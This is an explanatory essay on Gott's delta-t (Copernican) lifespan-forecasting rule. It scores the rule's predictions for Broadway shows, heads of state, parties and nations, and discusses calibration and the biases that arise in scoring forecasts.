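# How Gott's delta-t predictions turned out: Broadway shows, political leaders and institutions

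## How to forecast a lifespan from age alone, and how to score the forecast

The delta-t rule is a formula for forecasting how much longer a thing will last from how long it has lasted so far. J. Richard Gott, later an astrophysicist at Princeton University, thought of it in the summer of 1969 when he visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He had no special knowledge of East-West relations, but he recalled in *A grim reckoning* (1997) that he told a friend the wall had a 50% chance of lasting between two and two-thirds and 24 more years. It came down twenty years later, in November 1989.

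Gott published the rule only after the wall fell, in the journal *Nature* on 27 May 1993. According to Ferris (1999), in *How to Predict Everything*, the success at Berlin spurred him to write it up. That order of events matters when judging the rule by its record, because we would probably never have heard of the forecast if the wall had come down in 1970. The friend is the only witness to it whom Gott mentions, and by Gott's own odds it had an even chance of coming true. Larger tests came later, including one on the 44 shows running in New York on the day the paper appeared and one on the 313 political leaders in office that day. To interpret their results, one has to know exactly what the rule forecasts and when a forecast counts as having come true.

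### From a random moment to an interval

Astronomers since Copernicus have assumed that our place in the universe is probably not special. Gott extends this to time with his Copernican principle (in time), which assumes that you are not observing a thing at a special moment in its lifetime. He saw the Berlin Wall because he happened to have a holiday, not because it was going up or coming down, so his visit could equally well have fallen anywhere in the wall's history.

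Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, gives the derivation for odds of 95%. Cut the whole lifetime of the thing, from beginning to end, into 40 equal parts. Each part makes up 2.5% of the total, so a random moment has a 95% chance of falling in neither the first part nor the last. Now take the extremes. An observer at the very end of the first part has one part behind her and 39 ahead, which makes the future duration 39 times the past duration. An observer at the very start of the last part has 39 parts behind her and one ahead, and the future duration is 1/39 of the past. Every moment between these two gives a ratio between these two. Hence, with 95% probability,

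past duration ÷ 39 < future duration < 39 × past duration.

This is the 95% interval. The 50% interval comes from dividing the lifetime into quarters instead. A random moment has a 50% chance of falling in the middle two quarters, in which case the future duration is between one third and three times the past duration. For an eight-year-old wall, that means 2.67 to 24 more years.

Both intervals are cases of one formula. If *p* is the past duration and *f* is the future duration, then *f* is at least *Y* times *p* exactly when the share of the lifetime already gone, *p*/(*p* + *f*), is no larger than 1/(1 + *Y*). Every share between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so the probability of this is 1/(1 + *Y*). When *Y* is 1, the probability is one half, so the thing is as likely as not to last at least as long again as it already has. Caves (2000), a physicist and persistent critic of the rule, sets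 out the same algebra in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* but denies that the odds still follow once you know how old the thing is.

Gott used this method when a reporter from *The Wall Street Journal* asked him on 20 October 1999 how long it would be until the next record one-day fall in the Dow Jones average, an index of leading American shares. The existing record, a drop of 554 points, had stood for 723 days.

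| Multiple of the past duration (*Y*) | Further days | Chance of lasting at least that long |
|---|---|---|
| 1/39 | 18.5 | 97.5% |
| 1/3 | 241 | 75% |
| 1 | 723 | 50% |
| 3 | 2,169 | 25% |
| 9 | 6,507 | 10% |
| 39 | 28,197 | 2.5% |

Gott therefore told her, with 95% confidence, that between 7 November 1999 and 31 December 2076 either a bigger drop would come or people would stop recording the index. A bigger drop, of 617 points, came on 14 April 2000, 177 days after the forecast. This was a hit for the 95% interval but a miss for the 50% interval, which did not begin until day 241.

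Eighteen days to 77 years is a very wide range. Whatever a thing's age, the upper limit of its 95% interval is 39 × 39 = 1,521 times the lower, and the upper limit of its 50% interval is nine times the lower. The probability of very long durations also falls so slowly that the rule gives no finite average for the future duration. The median future duration equals the past duration and is the closest the rule comes to a single best guess.

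### Where Gott would not use it

Gott limits the rule to things you observe at a random moment in their lifetime. You cannot use it at a friend's wedding, because you are there to see the marriage begin. One minute after the vows, it would predict that the marriage would last less than 39 more minutes. You also cannot use it on the universe, because intelligent observers appeared only long after the Big Bang and so see only part of its timeline. For something like a human life, Gott says, actuarial data (statistics on how long other people have lived) give a better forecast. He thinks the rule is most useful where no such data exist, as with the human race, because we know of only one.

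Gott does not think better data would make the rule wrong, and he compares it to an X-ray telescope to explain why. One telescope locates an X-ray source within a box one degree wide and is right 95% of the time. A later instrument narrows the box to half a degree and is also right 95% of the time. The second is more useful, but the first still performed as its makers promised. On this view, forecasts can be right at the stated rate and still give very little information, so checking that rate does not measure how informative they are.

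Gott may not keep strictly to his own conditions. He invited the readers of *New Scientist* to forecast the future of their current relationships, their employers and their countries. He also applied the rule to himself, although there are plenty of statistics on men of his age. At 46.3 years old, he could expect, with 95% confidence, at least 1.2 and less than 1,806 more years. Caves took such examples to mean that Gott was offering a universal rule, to be used whatever else one knows. The philosophers Monton and Kierland, in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, call that reading uncharitable, because Gott concedes that a radioactive particle's age has no bearing on how long it will last if you know its rate of decay. But they too think he forgets the restriction when he discusses relationships. Bostrom (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument*, complains that Gott never discusses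 in any detail when the rule applies in practice, which seems fair.

Anyone can collect statistics on plays and politicians, so Gott and others have tested the rule largely on cases where Gott himself would recommend a better method. It is hard to see how they could have done otherwise, since the things the rule is meant for are mostly unique or very slow to end.

### What counts as a success

To test the rule on a whole set of things, a tester should first fix the sample and the date, before any outcome is known. Otherwise the tester can pick cases where the rule is already known to have worked, such as the Berlin Wall. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes the gold standard for any forecaster, human or machine, as making forecasts while the questions are still open, waiting, and then scoring them. For the delta-t rule, the sample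 should also include everything of the chosen kind that is running on that date, because the derivation assumes a random moment in a lifetime, and selecting famous or long-running cases makes the moment less random.

A forecast also has to define what counts as an ending. A government may end when the prime minister resigns or when the party loses power, and the two dates can be years apart. In general, Gott counts a thing as over when it ceases to exist or when nobody is left to observe it, whichever comes first. The forecast for the Dow named its two possible endings. Human spaceflight was 32 years old in 1993, and Gott gave it between 10 months and 1,248 more years. He specified that the upper limit refers to the total number of future years of flight, however many idle periods come in between. Details like these can turn a miss into a hit, so they should be settled in the forecast, before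 scoring begins.

Spaceflight also outlived its lower limit, in 1994, and Gott wrote that "the first half of the prediction has already come true". That is a reasonable description, but the programme could still outlast the upper limit, which falls in the thirty-third century, so the forecast could stay open until then. A case is decided when its outcome can no longer change, because the thing has ended or has outlived the upper limit. The hit rate is the share of decided cases in which the outcome fell inside the interval. Anything still running between the two limits is undecided and belongs in neither the numerator nor the denominator.

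Even then, the score can be biased, because forecasts about short-lived things resolve first. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated 100,000 random events and a perfect forecaster who knew the true probability of each one. When Lehmann scored this forecaster before all the deadlines had passed, the probabilities looked too low, because the questions already resolved were disproportionately those where the event had happened early. The effect also appears in real data. Of 2,018 questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus, only 35 had deadlines still to come, but including them raised the frequency of the events, relative to the forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points. Lehmann recommends leaving out every question whose deadline is in the future, even if the answer is already known, and Paleka and colleagues recommend much the same.

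For the delta-t rule that remedy is mostly impractical, because the deadline is 39 times the past duration. But we can calculate the size of the distortion with the formula 1/(1 + *Y*). Suppose a large group of things are all ten years old and the rule's odds are exactly right for them. The lower limit is about three months, and everything that ends before then is a miss, so the hit rate starts at zero. After one year 9.1% of the group have ended, including 2.5% that ended too early, so the hit rate is 72.5%. It reaches 95% after ten years and then climbs slowly to 97.4% until year 390, when the remaining survivors outlive the upper limit and become misses, which brings it back to 95%. A hit rate taken partway through can therefore be too low or too high, and a tester should always report how many cases remain open beside it. Counting the survivors as successes would be worse, because the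 score would stay at 97.5% from the fourth month until year 390.

### Calibration, overall and by age

A single correct forecast at 95% confidence is weak evidence for the rule. Caves makes this point with Gott's forecast for the journal *Nature*, which was 123 years old in 1993 and which the rule gave between 3.15 and about 4,800 more years. Anyone could have picked an interval that wide without a theory and been right. A good 95% rule should also miss about 5% of the time. A forecaster who always answered "between one second and a billion years" would almost never miss, so those forecasts could not be described as 95% intervals.

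This agreement between stated odds and results is called calibration. A calibrated forecaster's 95% intervals should contain the outcome about 95% of the time, and 50% intervals about half the time. With the delta-t rule's 95% intervals, one case in 40 should end too soon and one in 40 should last too long. Checking this takes a fair number of cases. If the outcomes are independent, a perfectly calibrated rule has a 36% chance of getting twenty out of twenty 95% forecasts right. A rule that really holds only 90% of the time has a 12% chance of doing the same, so twenty correct forecasts would not distinguish the two rules very well.

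Calibration by age is a stricter test. It requires the stated odds to hold separately for young, middle-aged and old cases. A rule can pass the overall test and fail this one, as Gott's does for human lifespans. Using mortality and population tables, Gott calculated that the 95% interval should prove right for 96% of all the people alive on 27 May 1993, with the highest success rate among the middle-aged and lower rates among the very young and the very old. The interval gives a one-year-old at most 39 more years, and most one-year-olds live longer than that. It gives a 95-year-old at least 2.4 more years, and many die sooner. For a 40-year-old it runs from one year to 1,560, so it is almost certain to be right. The failures at both ends of life and the near-certain successes in the middle average out to close to 95%.

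*Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) draws the distinction behind this example, between the odds for all running cases taken together and the odds for cases of one particular age. Gott answers that one should not apply the rule to cases chosen for being the youngest or the oldest, since they are special by definition. That protects the odds for all cases together, but it is less help to somebody with a single case, who must know its age to use the rule and can therefore usually tell whether it is young or old.

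## The test on 44 New York shows

On 27 May 1993, the day *Nature* published his *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, Gott looked up all 44 plays and musicals listed in *The New Yorker*, both on Broadway and in New York's smaller off-Broadway theatres. He phoned each theatre to ask when its show had opened, and calculated a 95% interval for how much longer the show would run. He could then check each prediction by noting when the show closed.

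Theatre suits a test like this because most shows close within a few years, their closing dates are public, and runs last anywhere from a few days to several decades.

The design also meets the conditions for a fair test. Gott fixed the sample in advance and included every show on a list someone else had compiled. The date came from a science journal's printing schedule, which is unrelated to the theatre season, so it was nearly as good as a date chosen at random.

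The published record of the test gives few details. Gott chose the shows, made the forecasts and kept the score himself. His 2007 paper gives figures for only five of the shows and refers readers to a chapter he published in 1996, *Our Future in the Universe*. His 1997 *New Scientist* article adds a sixth. The 1996 chapter cannot contain the full results, because eight of the shows were still running in late 1997. Anyone rescoring the test would need the opening and closing dates of the other 38 shows.

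Each show's predicted interval also depends on whether Gott counted its age from the official opening or from the first preview. New York shows usually play previews to paying audiences before they officially open. This makes almost no difference for a musical that has run for ten years. But a play that opened a week ago after two weeks of previews is either seven or 21 days old, and counting from the first preview triples both limits of its interval.

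It is also unclear from the two articles whether the 44 included limited runs, whose producers announce the closing date in advance. Limited runs would probably not have hurt the score. If a play has a fixed run of eight weeks, the rule fails only if you happen to look during the first or last day and a half, so it still succeeds 95% of the time, as it should. But applying the rule to limited runs would have been slightly odd, since Gott could have learned the exact closing dates by calling the theatres.

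### The tally since 1993

Gott reported in *New Scientist* that 36 of the shows had closed by November 1997, all within their predicted intervals. The number was still 36 in July 1999, when Gott told Ferris that he was "batting a thousand", baseball slang for a perfect record. Four more shows had closed by the time of the 2007 paper and another two by 2016, all within their intervals.

| Date of count | Closed inside the interval | Closed outside it | Still open | Lowest final hit rate still possible |
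|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1997 | 36 | 0 | 8 | 82% |
| 2007 | 40 | 0 | 4 | 91% |
| 2016 | 42 | 0 | 2 | 95.5% |

The last column assumes that every show still open will outlive its upper limit. This outcome is not very likely, but it is the only way the remaining predictions can fail, because all of these shows had passed their lower limits by 2007. Counting forecasts early can give a misleading hit rate, as the ten-year-old things in the previous section illustrated, but so few cases remain open here that the distortion is small.

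Thirty-six of the 44 shows closed in the first four and a half years, and none closed in the following twenty months. By then only the very long runs remained, including *Cats*, which closed in September 2000, and *Miss Saigon*, which closed in January 2001.

Gott's articles do not name the two shows that were still running in 2016. Three shows were running both on the day of the forecast and in 2016, which is one too many. They are *The Phantom of the Opera*, which opened in 1988, the murder mystery *Perfect Crime*, from 1987, and the Blue Man Group's show, from 1991. Perhaps one of them was missing from the magazine's listings, or Gott counted it as closed. *Phantom* closed in April 2023 and Blue Man Group in February 2025, both inside their intervals. *Phantom* was one of the biggest musicals on Broadway and was almost certainly on Gott's list, so the score in December 2026 should be at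 least 43 out of 43.

If the last show is *Blue Man Group*, the test is over and Gott was right about all 44. If it is *Perfect Crime*, the upper limit falls in the 2230s and the prediction could stay undecided until then.

Whichever of the three candidates was on Gott's list, the last case had not become a miss by 5 December 2026. By then, 12,245 days had passed since the forecast, so a show that was still open could have outlived its upper limit only if it was less than 314 days old in May 1993, and so opened after the middle of July 1992. All three candidates opened before that.

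### The six shows with published figures

These are the shows for which Gott gave both durations, in days. The 95% interval is correct if between 2.5% and 97.5% of the run had already passed at the time of the prediction, and the 50% interval is correct if between 25% and 75% had passed.

| Show | Past duration | Future duration | 95% interval | Share of run already gone | Inside the 50% interval? |
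|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Marisol* | 7 | 10 | 0.2 to 273 | 41% | Yes |
| *Kiss of the Spider Woman* | 24 | 765 | 0.6 to 936 | 3% | No, ran longer |
| *Oleanna* | 226 | 234 | 5.8 to 8,814 | 49% | Yes |
| *The Will Rogers Follies* | 757 | 101 | 19 to 29,523 | 88% | No, closed sooner |
| *Miss Saigon* | 777 | 2,803 | 20 to 30,303 | 22% | No, ran longer |
| *Cats* | 3,885 | 2,663 | 100 to 151,515 | 59% | Yes |

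All six shows fall inside the 95% interval and three fall inside the 50% interval, as expected if the rule is correct. But Gott picked the shows rather than drawing them at random, which makes the result less informative. He introduced five of them as "notable examples", and the six include some of the most famous musicals of the period and cover a wide range of ages. Even with a random draw, three out of six would be weak evidence, because a rule whose 50% intervals held only a third of the time would produce that result more than one time in five.

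The median forecast is that a show will run for as long again as it already has. This was wrong by only eight days for *Oleanna*, which Gott observed almost exactly halfway through its run, but by more than two years for *Kiss of the Spider Woman*.

*Kiss of the Spider Woman* was also the closest of the six to a miss. It closed 171 days before its upper limit, but that margin depended heavily on the date of the forecast. If *Nature*, a weekly, had published the paper one issue earlier, on 20 May, the musical would have been 17 days old with 772 days still to run. The upper limit would then have been 663 days, and the prediction would have failed. *Marisol* would also have been a problem, because by Gott's figures it opened that day, and a show with a past duration of zero gets an interval from zero to zero. Presumably he would have excluded it for the same reason that he excludes weddings.

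The rule should miss about one show in 20, so none of this counts against it. A week's delay at a journal could have made the difference between a perfect score and one or two misses, which suggests that the difference isn't very important.

For every show in the table, nearly all the risk of a failed prediction came from one of the two limits, and which one depended on whether the show was new or old. The lower limit for *Marisol* was about four hours, so in practice its prediction could fail only if the show ran past late February 1994. The prediction for *Cats* could in theory have failed if the show ran for more than 414 years, but the real risk was that it would close before early September 1993.

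### How much a perfect score proves

If the shows are independent and the 95% intervals hold 95% of the time, the chance of getting 42 out of 42 is 0.95^42, or about 12%. The most likely result was two misses, with a chance of 28%. Gott did a little better than he should have expected, but not surprisingly so. He would have needed 59 successes in a row for the chance to fall below 5%.

The same calculation for other possible success rates gives a better idea of what the test can tell us:

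| True success rate of the intervals | Chance of 42 out of 42 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2% |
| 95% | 12% |
| 99% | 66% |

The result is fairly strong evidence that the intervals hold more than 90% of the time for New York shows, since a badly overconfident rule would very likely have missed at least once. But the test is poor at distinguishing 95% from 99%. If anything, the result favours 99%, because a perfect score is more than five times as likely at that rate as at 95%. This might raise a mild worry about calibration, but 42 shows are too few to decide.

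The assumption of independence is also doubtful. All 44 shows competed for the same audience in the same city, and a recession or a bad winter would have hurt many of them at once. If their outcomes were correlated, the 42 results are weaker evidence than 42 independent trials would be. A perfect score would be more likely by luck, even for a rule that is not well calibrated, so the 1.2% in the table is probably too low.

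Gott could have learned much more from the same phone calls by scoring the 50% intervals as well. With 44 shows, the expected number of successes is 22, give or take about three, so a result of 12 or 35 would have been a clear sign that something was wrong. It would have been better still to check whether the fractions of the runs already completed were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, as the rule assumes. If most of the 44 shows had been in the last third of their runs, the rule would have been wrong about New York theatre, but every 95% interval could still have held. The 95% test only checks whether shows were in the first or last 2.5% of their runs, where few should be if the rule is right.

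### Press coverage and two common errors

Gott's test on the shows became famous through Ferris, who interviewed him for *The New Yorker* of 12 July 1999. Gott had used the magazine's own listings for it. The blog Farnam Street, which reproduces long passages of the article, notes that Ferris gives the lower limit for the Berlin Wall as two-thirds of a year, when it should be two and two-thirds years. The reproduced passages include Ferris's admission that Gott's predictions are "broad", which he illustrates with *Cats*.

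From the beginning, the theatre forecasts mostly served to introduce the subject of human extinction. Ferris asked his friends how long the human race would last, and most of them said either less than 200 years or more than ten million. Gott put this down to people liking to think that they live in special times. In *New Scientist* he had already called the theatre forecasts "all good fun" before moving on to human extinction. Many readers therefore met the perfect score as a reason to believe a forecast about human survival, which is very unlike the run of a Broadway musical, though it is understandable that a journalist would tell the story in that order.

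A short notice of Ferris's article on ChemEd X, a website for chemistry teachers, objected that Gott chose examples where endings are likely to follow a Poisson process, meaning that they occur at random at a steady rate, and avoided those where some mechanism would make the rule fail. It gave the example of a person aged 100, who by the rule would probably live to 110 or 120. The rule in fact predicts even longer survival, with an 83% chance of reaching 120 and an even chance of reaching 200. The complaint about selection has some force for Gott's examples in general, but less for the 44 shows, because Gott chose the category and not the individual shows. Caves, who subscribed to the magazine, was annoyed enough by Ferris's article to write a mathematical rebuttal.

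That rebuttal led to *Point, Counterpoint and the Duration of Everything* (Glanz 2000), an essay for *The New York Times*. Glanz had listened to what he called the "delta-t lecture" until the small hours of a summer night in Princeton in 1996. He then asked Gott when the Chicago White Sox, who had last won baseball's World Series in 1917, would win it again. Gott answered, with 95% confidence, that they would not win in the next two years but would win before the year 5077, if the team still existed. Glanz suspected that the reasoning was flawed and did not write about it, which he regretted after Ferris wrote about it.

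The White Sox won in 2005, so the prediction was correct. But Caves calculated that the rule gave them only a 10% chance of winning by then, whereas assuming that every club has the same chance each year gives 26%. The equal-chance assumption gave the better forecast here, and it requires only the number of teams in the league.

Glanz is sympathetic and mostly accurate, but he wrongly traces the factor of 39 to "an area of probability of a bell curve". The factor is 97.5% divided by 2.5%, and it follows from the assumption that you are equally likely to observe a thing at any point in its lifetime. A bell curve describes quantities that cluster around an average, such as people's heights. The mistake matters a little, because a reader who believes it will think the rule depends on lifetimes having a typical length with moderate variation on either side, which the runs of New York shows do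 not have.

Glanz also wrote that humanity is likely to last another 200,000 to 8 million years. Those are roughly Gott's limits for our total lifetime, including the 200,000 years we have already had. Gott's forecast for our remaining time starts at 5,100 years, so Glanz's lower limit is 39 times too high.

John Tierney returned to the subject in *The New York Times* in 2007, in a column mainly about colonising space, and *The Washington Post* covered it in 2017. By 2019, when Poundstone published *The Doomsday Calculation*, a book for general readers, the Broadway forecasts had become a standard example, along with the Berlin Wall and celebrity marriages. Poundstone at first thought Gott's argument about human extinction was "completely nuts" but ended up finding no error in it.

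The other common error is to give the score as 42 out of 44. Two of the 44 shows were still undecided, so the hit rate at that point was 42 out of 42. Koehrsen, in *The Copernican Principle And How To Use Statistics*, a blog post for data scientists, credits Gott with correctly predicting the runs of 42 out of 44 shows. Most readers will take this to mean that he got two wrong. They may also calculate a hit rate of 95.5% and conclude that the rule performed almost exactly as advertised.

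## The test on 313 political leaders, and forecasts for governments and nations

Forty-two shows are too few to distinguish a rule that is right 95% of the time from one that is right 99% of the time, but 313 political leaders are enough. For his 2007 paper on human spaceflight, Gott took every head of state and head of government of an independent country in office on 27 May 1993, the same date as in the theatre test. He calculated a 95% interval for how much longer each would stay in office. The dates came from Wikipedia and worldstatesmen.org.

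Most of these leaders had already left office when Gott scored the forecasts, so he was reconstructing them rather than making them in advance. This matters less than it might seem, because the date was already fixed and he included everyone in office, so he couldn't pick favourable cases.

The rule's predictions were right for 295 leaders and wrong for 17, and one case was undecided. The hit rate was 295 out of 312, or 94.55%. A perfectly calibrated rule would have missed about 16.

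Some of the leaders were still in power, so Gott needed an assumption to close so many cases. Elizabeth II had been queen for 15,086 days, which gave her between 386 and 588,354 more. Because that upper limit was 1,611 years away, Gott assumed that no leader would serve past the age of 100 and counted her as a success. The assumption seems harmless. Elizabeth died in 2022 at 96, and no national leader since 1800 has been older. Paul Biya, the president of Cameroon, is 93 and might conceivably reach 100 in office, but that would not make his forecast fail, because its upper limit falls in the twenty-fifth century.

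### How precise the figure is

If the 312 cases are independent, the result is compatible with a true success rate of roughly 91% to 97%. A rule that was right 90% of the time would have had less than a 1% chance of missing so few, and one that was right 99% of the time would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of missing so many. The result is much better evidence of calibration than the perfect score on Broadway.

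The cases are not fully independent. There were only about 190 countries in 1993, so many countries had two leaders on the list, and one election or coup could remove both. Cambodia was voting that week in a UN-run election. Chea Sim, the head of state, had left office by 14 June, and Hun Sen ceased to be sole prime minister on 2 July. Elizabeth II was queen of 16 independent countries, and Gott does not say whether she counts once or 16 times. The true margin of error is probably somewhat wider than 91% to 97%, but it is hard to say by how much.

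Hun Sen's result also depends on how an ending is defined. He had been prime minister for more than eight years, so his lower limit was 78 days. He lost sole charge of the government after 36 days, which would be a miss. But he was back as second prime minister by September and stayed in power until 2023, so a tester who treats this as one unbroken tenure would score a hit.

Starting dates cause the same trouble. Isaias Afwerki became president of newly independent Eritrea on 24 May 1993, three days before the forecast, which gives an upper limit of 117 days. He is still president. If his tenure starts in 1991, when he began to run the territory's provisional government, the upper limit is about 81 years and the forecast counts as a success.

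The paper does not list the 17 misses or show which limit each one broke. A calibrated rule should produce about eight misses at each end, so if all 17 were at one end, the rule would have a serious fault that the total would not reveal. Public dates of office show misses of both kinds. Brian Mulroney had been prime minister of Canada for 3,174 days, so his lower limit was another 81 days, but he left after 29. King Baudouin of Belgium had a lower limit of another 392 days and died after 65. Ezer Weizman had been president of Israel for two weeks, so his upper limit was another 546 days, but he stayed for seven years.

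### The undecided leader

Gott does not name the leader whose case was still open. That leader had to be in office at the time of the count and able to stay in power past the predicted upper limit before turning 100, so he or she must have been fairly young and new to the job in May 1993. Even a 40-year-old must have been in office for less than about 18 months by then.

Emomali Rahmon of Tajikistan fits, since he was 40 and had become head of state as chairman of parliament on 19 or 20 November 1992, about 189 days before the forecast. Gott dates his count to July 2003, which may be an error because the paper treats 2006 as the present, but Rahmon qualifies in either year. This identification is inferred from the dates, and it is wrong if Gott counted Rahmon's chairmanship and his presidency, which began in November 1994, as separate tenures.

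Rahmon's upper limit was about 7,370 days, which ran out in the summer of 2013. He won another seven-year term that November and was still president on 4 December 2026, when he flew to Tehran for a regional summit, according to the Tajik news agency Avesta.tj's *Эмомали Рахмон прибыл в Тегеран на саммит ОЭС* (2026). If he is the missing case, the forecast failed and the final score is 295 out of 313, or 94.2%. If the missing case is another leader who left in time, the score is 296 out of 313, or 94.6%.

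### Bill Clinton's three forecasts

Because Gott is American and sent the paper to a British journal, he looked more closely at the leaders of those two countries. All three forecasts came true, but this is weak evidence for the method, because a calibrated 95% rule gets three out of three right 86% of the time. For Bill Clinton, who had been president for 127 days, Gott also made two forecasts by other methods, and the comparison is probably the most useful part of the paper.

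| Basis of the forecast | 95% interval, in further days | Upper limit divided by lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| Delta-t rule | 3 to 4,953 | 1,521 |
| Length of past presidencies | 72 to 4,295 | 60 |
| Constitutional rules and actuarial data | 226 to 2,796 | 12 |

The middle forecast assumes that Clinton is a typical president. There had been 41 earlier presidencies, and Clinton had already outlasted the shortest, William Henry Harrison's, which left 40. If he was equally likely to take any place when he and these 40 were ranked by time in office, the chance that he would come first or last was 2 in 41, or about 5%. So, with 95% confidence, he would serve longer than James Garfield (199 days) but not as long as Franklin Roosevelt (4,422 days).

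For the narrowest forecast, Gott used the 20 January end date of presidential terms and the Constitution's two-term limit. He then added the chances of death, assassination, resignation, impeachment and re-election, based on earlier presidents. He also allowed for the repeal of the two-term limit, because Americans had already repealed one amendment, the one on Prohibition.

Clinton left office 2,795 days later, after two full terms, so all three intervals were right. His time fell only one day short of the upper limit of 2,796 because that limit marks the end of a second term.

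The three forecasts were equally successful, but some were much more informative than others. The delta-t forecast for Clinton in May 1993 ranged from leaving office by the weekend to still being president in December 2006. The rule's other predictions about him were worse. The median forecast had him leaving around 1 October 1993, and the rule gave him only a 9% chance of completing his first term. I doubt anyone who followed American politics would have accepted those odds. The 50% interval was 42 to 381 more days in office, and he stayed more than six years beyond it.

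Gott points out that the other methods are harder to apply in countries without 40 previous leaders to compare. This is a fair defence of using the rule as a fallback.

### Time in power as a predictor

Some support for the rule comes from people who were not testing it. After the *Nature* paper appeared, Gott received a note from Henry Bienen, who had written *Of Time and Power* (1991) with Nicolas van de Walle. In a passage Gott quotes, they concluded from a statistical study of 2,256 leaders that the time a leader has already spent in power is a very good guide to how much longer they will stay. Of all the variables they examined, it was "the predictor that gives the most confidence".

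This is independent evidence, since the book came out two years before the rule. Across all these leaders, those who had already served longest tended to stay in power longest from then on. This counts against two simple alternatives: that leaders lose power at a constant rate, in which case time in office wouldn't help predict how much longer they would stay, and that they wear out over time, in which case the longest-serving would be the next to go.

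Many other formulas would also predict that long-serving leaders last longer, so this pattern does not show that the future duration has an even chance of exceeding the past duration, or that 39 is the right factor. The pattern may also come partly from mixing different kinds of leader. Someone who has ruled for 20 years is probably a monarch or a dictator, and such people tend to stay. In a country with fixed terms, longer service can mean less time left, as it does for an American president in the eighth year of office.

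### Governments that have fallen

Gott and others also applied the rule to individual parties, legislatures and nations. Four of these forecasts have been decided, and all four were correct at the 95% confidence level.

| Forecast | Past duration | 95% interval for the future | Future duration | Share of the lifetime already gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Conservatives in government | 14 years | 4.3 months to 546 years | 3.6 years | 80% |
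| Democratic control of the US House | 14,024 days | 359 to 546,936 days | 586 days | 96% |
| Democratic control of the US Senate | 2,336 days | 59 to 91,104 days | 586 days | 80% |
| Soviet Union | 55 years | 17 months to 2,145 years | 14 years | 80% |

Only the forecast for the Conservatives can be shown to have been written down before the outcome. Peter Landsberg, Jeff Dewynne and Colin Please, mathematicians at the University of Southampton, published it in *Nature* on 30 September 1993, and the party lost power on 2 May 1997. It is the best test of the four because it was public and was made by someone other than Gott.

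Glanz traces the forecast for the Soviet Union to a visit in 1977, but Gott did not publish the rule until more than a year after the country dissolved. The forecasts for Congress use the date of May 1993, but the 2007 paper cites no earlier publication of them, so Gott probably calculated them after he knew the result.

Gott chose the two houses of Congress because a party's control of them isn't limited by a human lifespan and could in principle last indefinitely. His forecast for the House nearly failed. The Democrats lost the House in January 1995 after holding it for exactly 40 years, so a forecast made at any time in 1994 would have fallen in the last fortieth of that period and failed.

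The table also has fewer independent successes than rows. The Democrats lost both houses in a single election. John Major, one of the 313 leaders, left office on the same day as the Conservatives, so that election also produced two successes.

Election schedules also give better forecasts. British law required a general election by the spring of 1997, so anyone could have named that as the most likely time for the Conservatives to lose power. Caves argues that human institutions usually have time scales that are easy to identify, and that following the news about something is normally more useful than any formula. He thought Gott's forecast for the Soviet Union could be no more than a lucky guess for someone who knew anything about the country's politics or industry. That seems a little harsh, since few people with that knowledge expected it to fall, but he is right that one success cannot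 settle whether the method works.

All four also ended too soon for the 50% interval, which required a future duration of at least a third of the past one. So did the marriage of Prince Charles and Princess Diana, another of Gott's examples, which was 11.8 years old in May 1993 and ended in divorce 3.26 years later. This need not mean that the rule is biased, because predictions about things that end soon are the first to be decided. A selection of finished examples made in 2007 could not include a party that would hold power until 2040.

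### Nations and institutions still standing

Other forecasts are only half-tested, because their subjects have outlived the lower limit but the upper limit is centuries or millennia away. In October 1993 Gott told the readers of *Equinox* magazine that Canada, then 126 years old, would last between 3 and 4,914 more years. Canada passed the lower limit around the beginning of 1997. Quebec had rejected independence by about one percentage point in a referendum in October 1995. If Quebec had voted for independence, Gott would have had to decide whether the rest of the country still counted as Canada.

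The longest list of this kind appeared in *The Wall Street Journal* on 1 January 2000, when the newspaper asked Gott about 14 famous things. By the time of his 2007 paper, all 14 still existed and seven had passed their lower limits: the internet, Microsoft, General Motors, the United States, the New York Stock Exchange, *The Wall Street Journal* and *The New York Times*. The city on Manhattan passed its lower limit in about 2009, and Oxford University had passed its own by 2023, if dated from the first known teaching there in 1096. Stonehenge, the Pantheon, the Great Wall of China, Christianity and the human race are still at least two decades from theirs.

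The forecast for General Motors may already be settled. The company went bankrupt in June 2009 and sold its main business to a new company, which took over the name. If General Motors ended then, it lasted nine and a half years after the forecast, and the forecast was right. If the new company is the same General Motors, the forecast stays open for another 3,500 years or so.

John Tierney's 2007 New York Times column, *A Survival Imperative for Space Colonization*, included newspapers among the things whose longevity Gott had successfully forecast. Both newspapers on the list were still publishing then and still are, but these forecasts are only half-tested, so it is too early to call them successes.

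We can test the list better without waiting for the upper limits, because the rule also gives each thing a probability of having ended by December 2026. That probability is about 52% for Microsoft and 47% for the internet, but only 11% for the United States and close to zero for the human race. Added up, the probabilities imply that about two of the 14 should have ended by then. None has, or one if General Motors counts. If the cases are independent, the chance that all 14 would survive was about 9%. This is weak evidence that the odds were too pessimistic for things this well established.

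*Against the Copernicans*, a 2007 post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, made the same complaint in advance and offered readers bets against the rule. One bet was on the World Wide Web, which was about 15 years old and, by the rule, had about a 45% chance of surviving until around 2025. The web did survive. That outcome is consistent with the rule's 95% interval and is not surprising at a 45% chance, but hardly anyone in 2007 would have bet against the web's survival.

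The four or five successes and no failures among these cases don't give a meaningful hit rate, because nobody drew up the list in advance. Caves lists the Third Reich, the Seven Wonders of the Ancient World and the Astronomical Society of the Pacific among the things to which Gott has applied the rule, but we can't know which nations, companies and parties Gott might have included instead. A party that lost power within a week of the forecast would count as a miss only if someone had included it.

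## Why the hit rate comes out near 95%, and what that leaves untested

If every play in a city ran for exactly 40 weeks and a new one opened each Monday, 40 plays would be running on any given day. The 95% interval would hold for 38 of them, a hit rate of exactly 95%. It would fail for the play in its first week, which would have more than 39 weeks left but an upper limit of less than 39 weeks, and for the play in its last week, which would close before reaching its lower limit.

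So the rule is certain to be wrong about two of the plays and right about the other 38. If you know only that a play is running, you can give its forecast a 95% chance of being right. But you need the play's age to make the forecast, and in this city the age determines whether the forecast is right.

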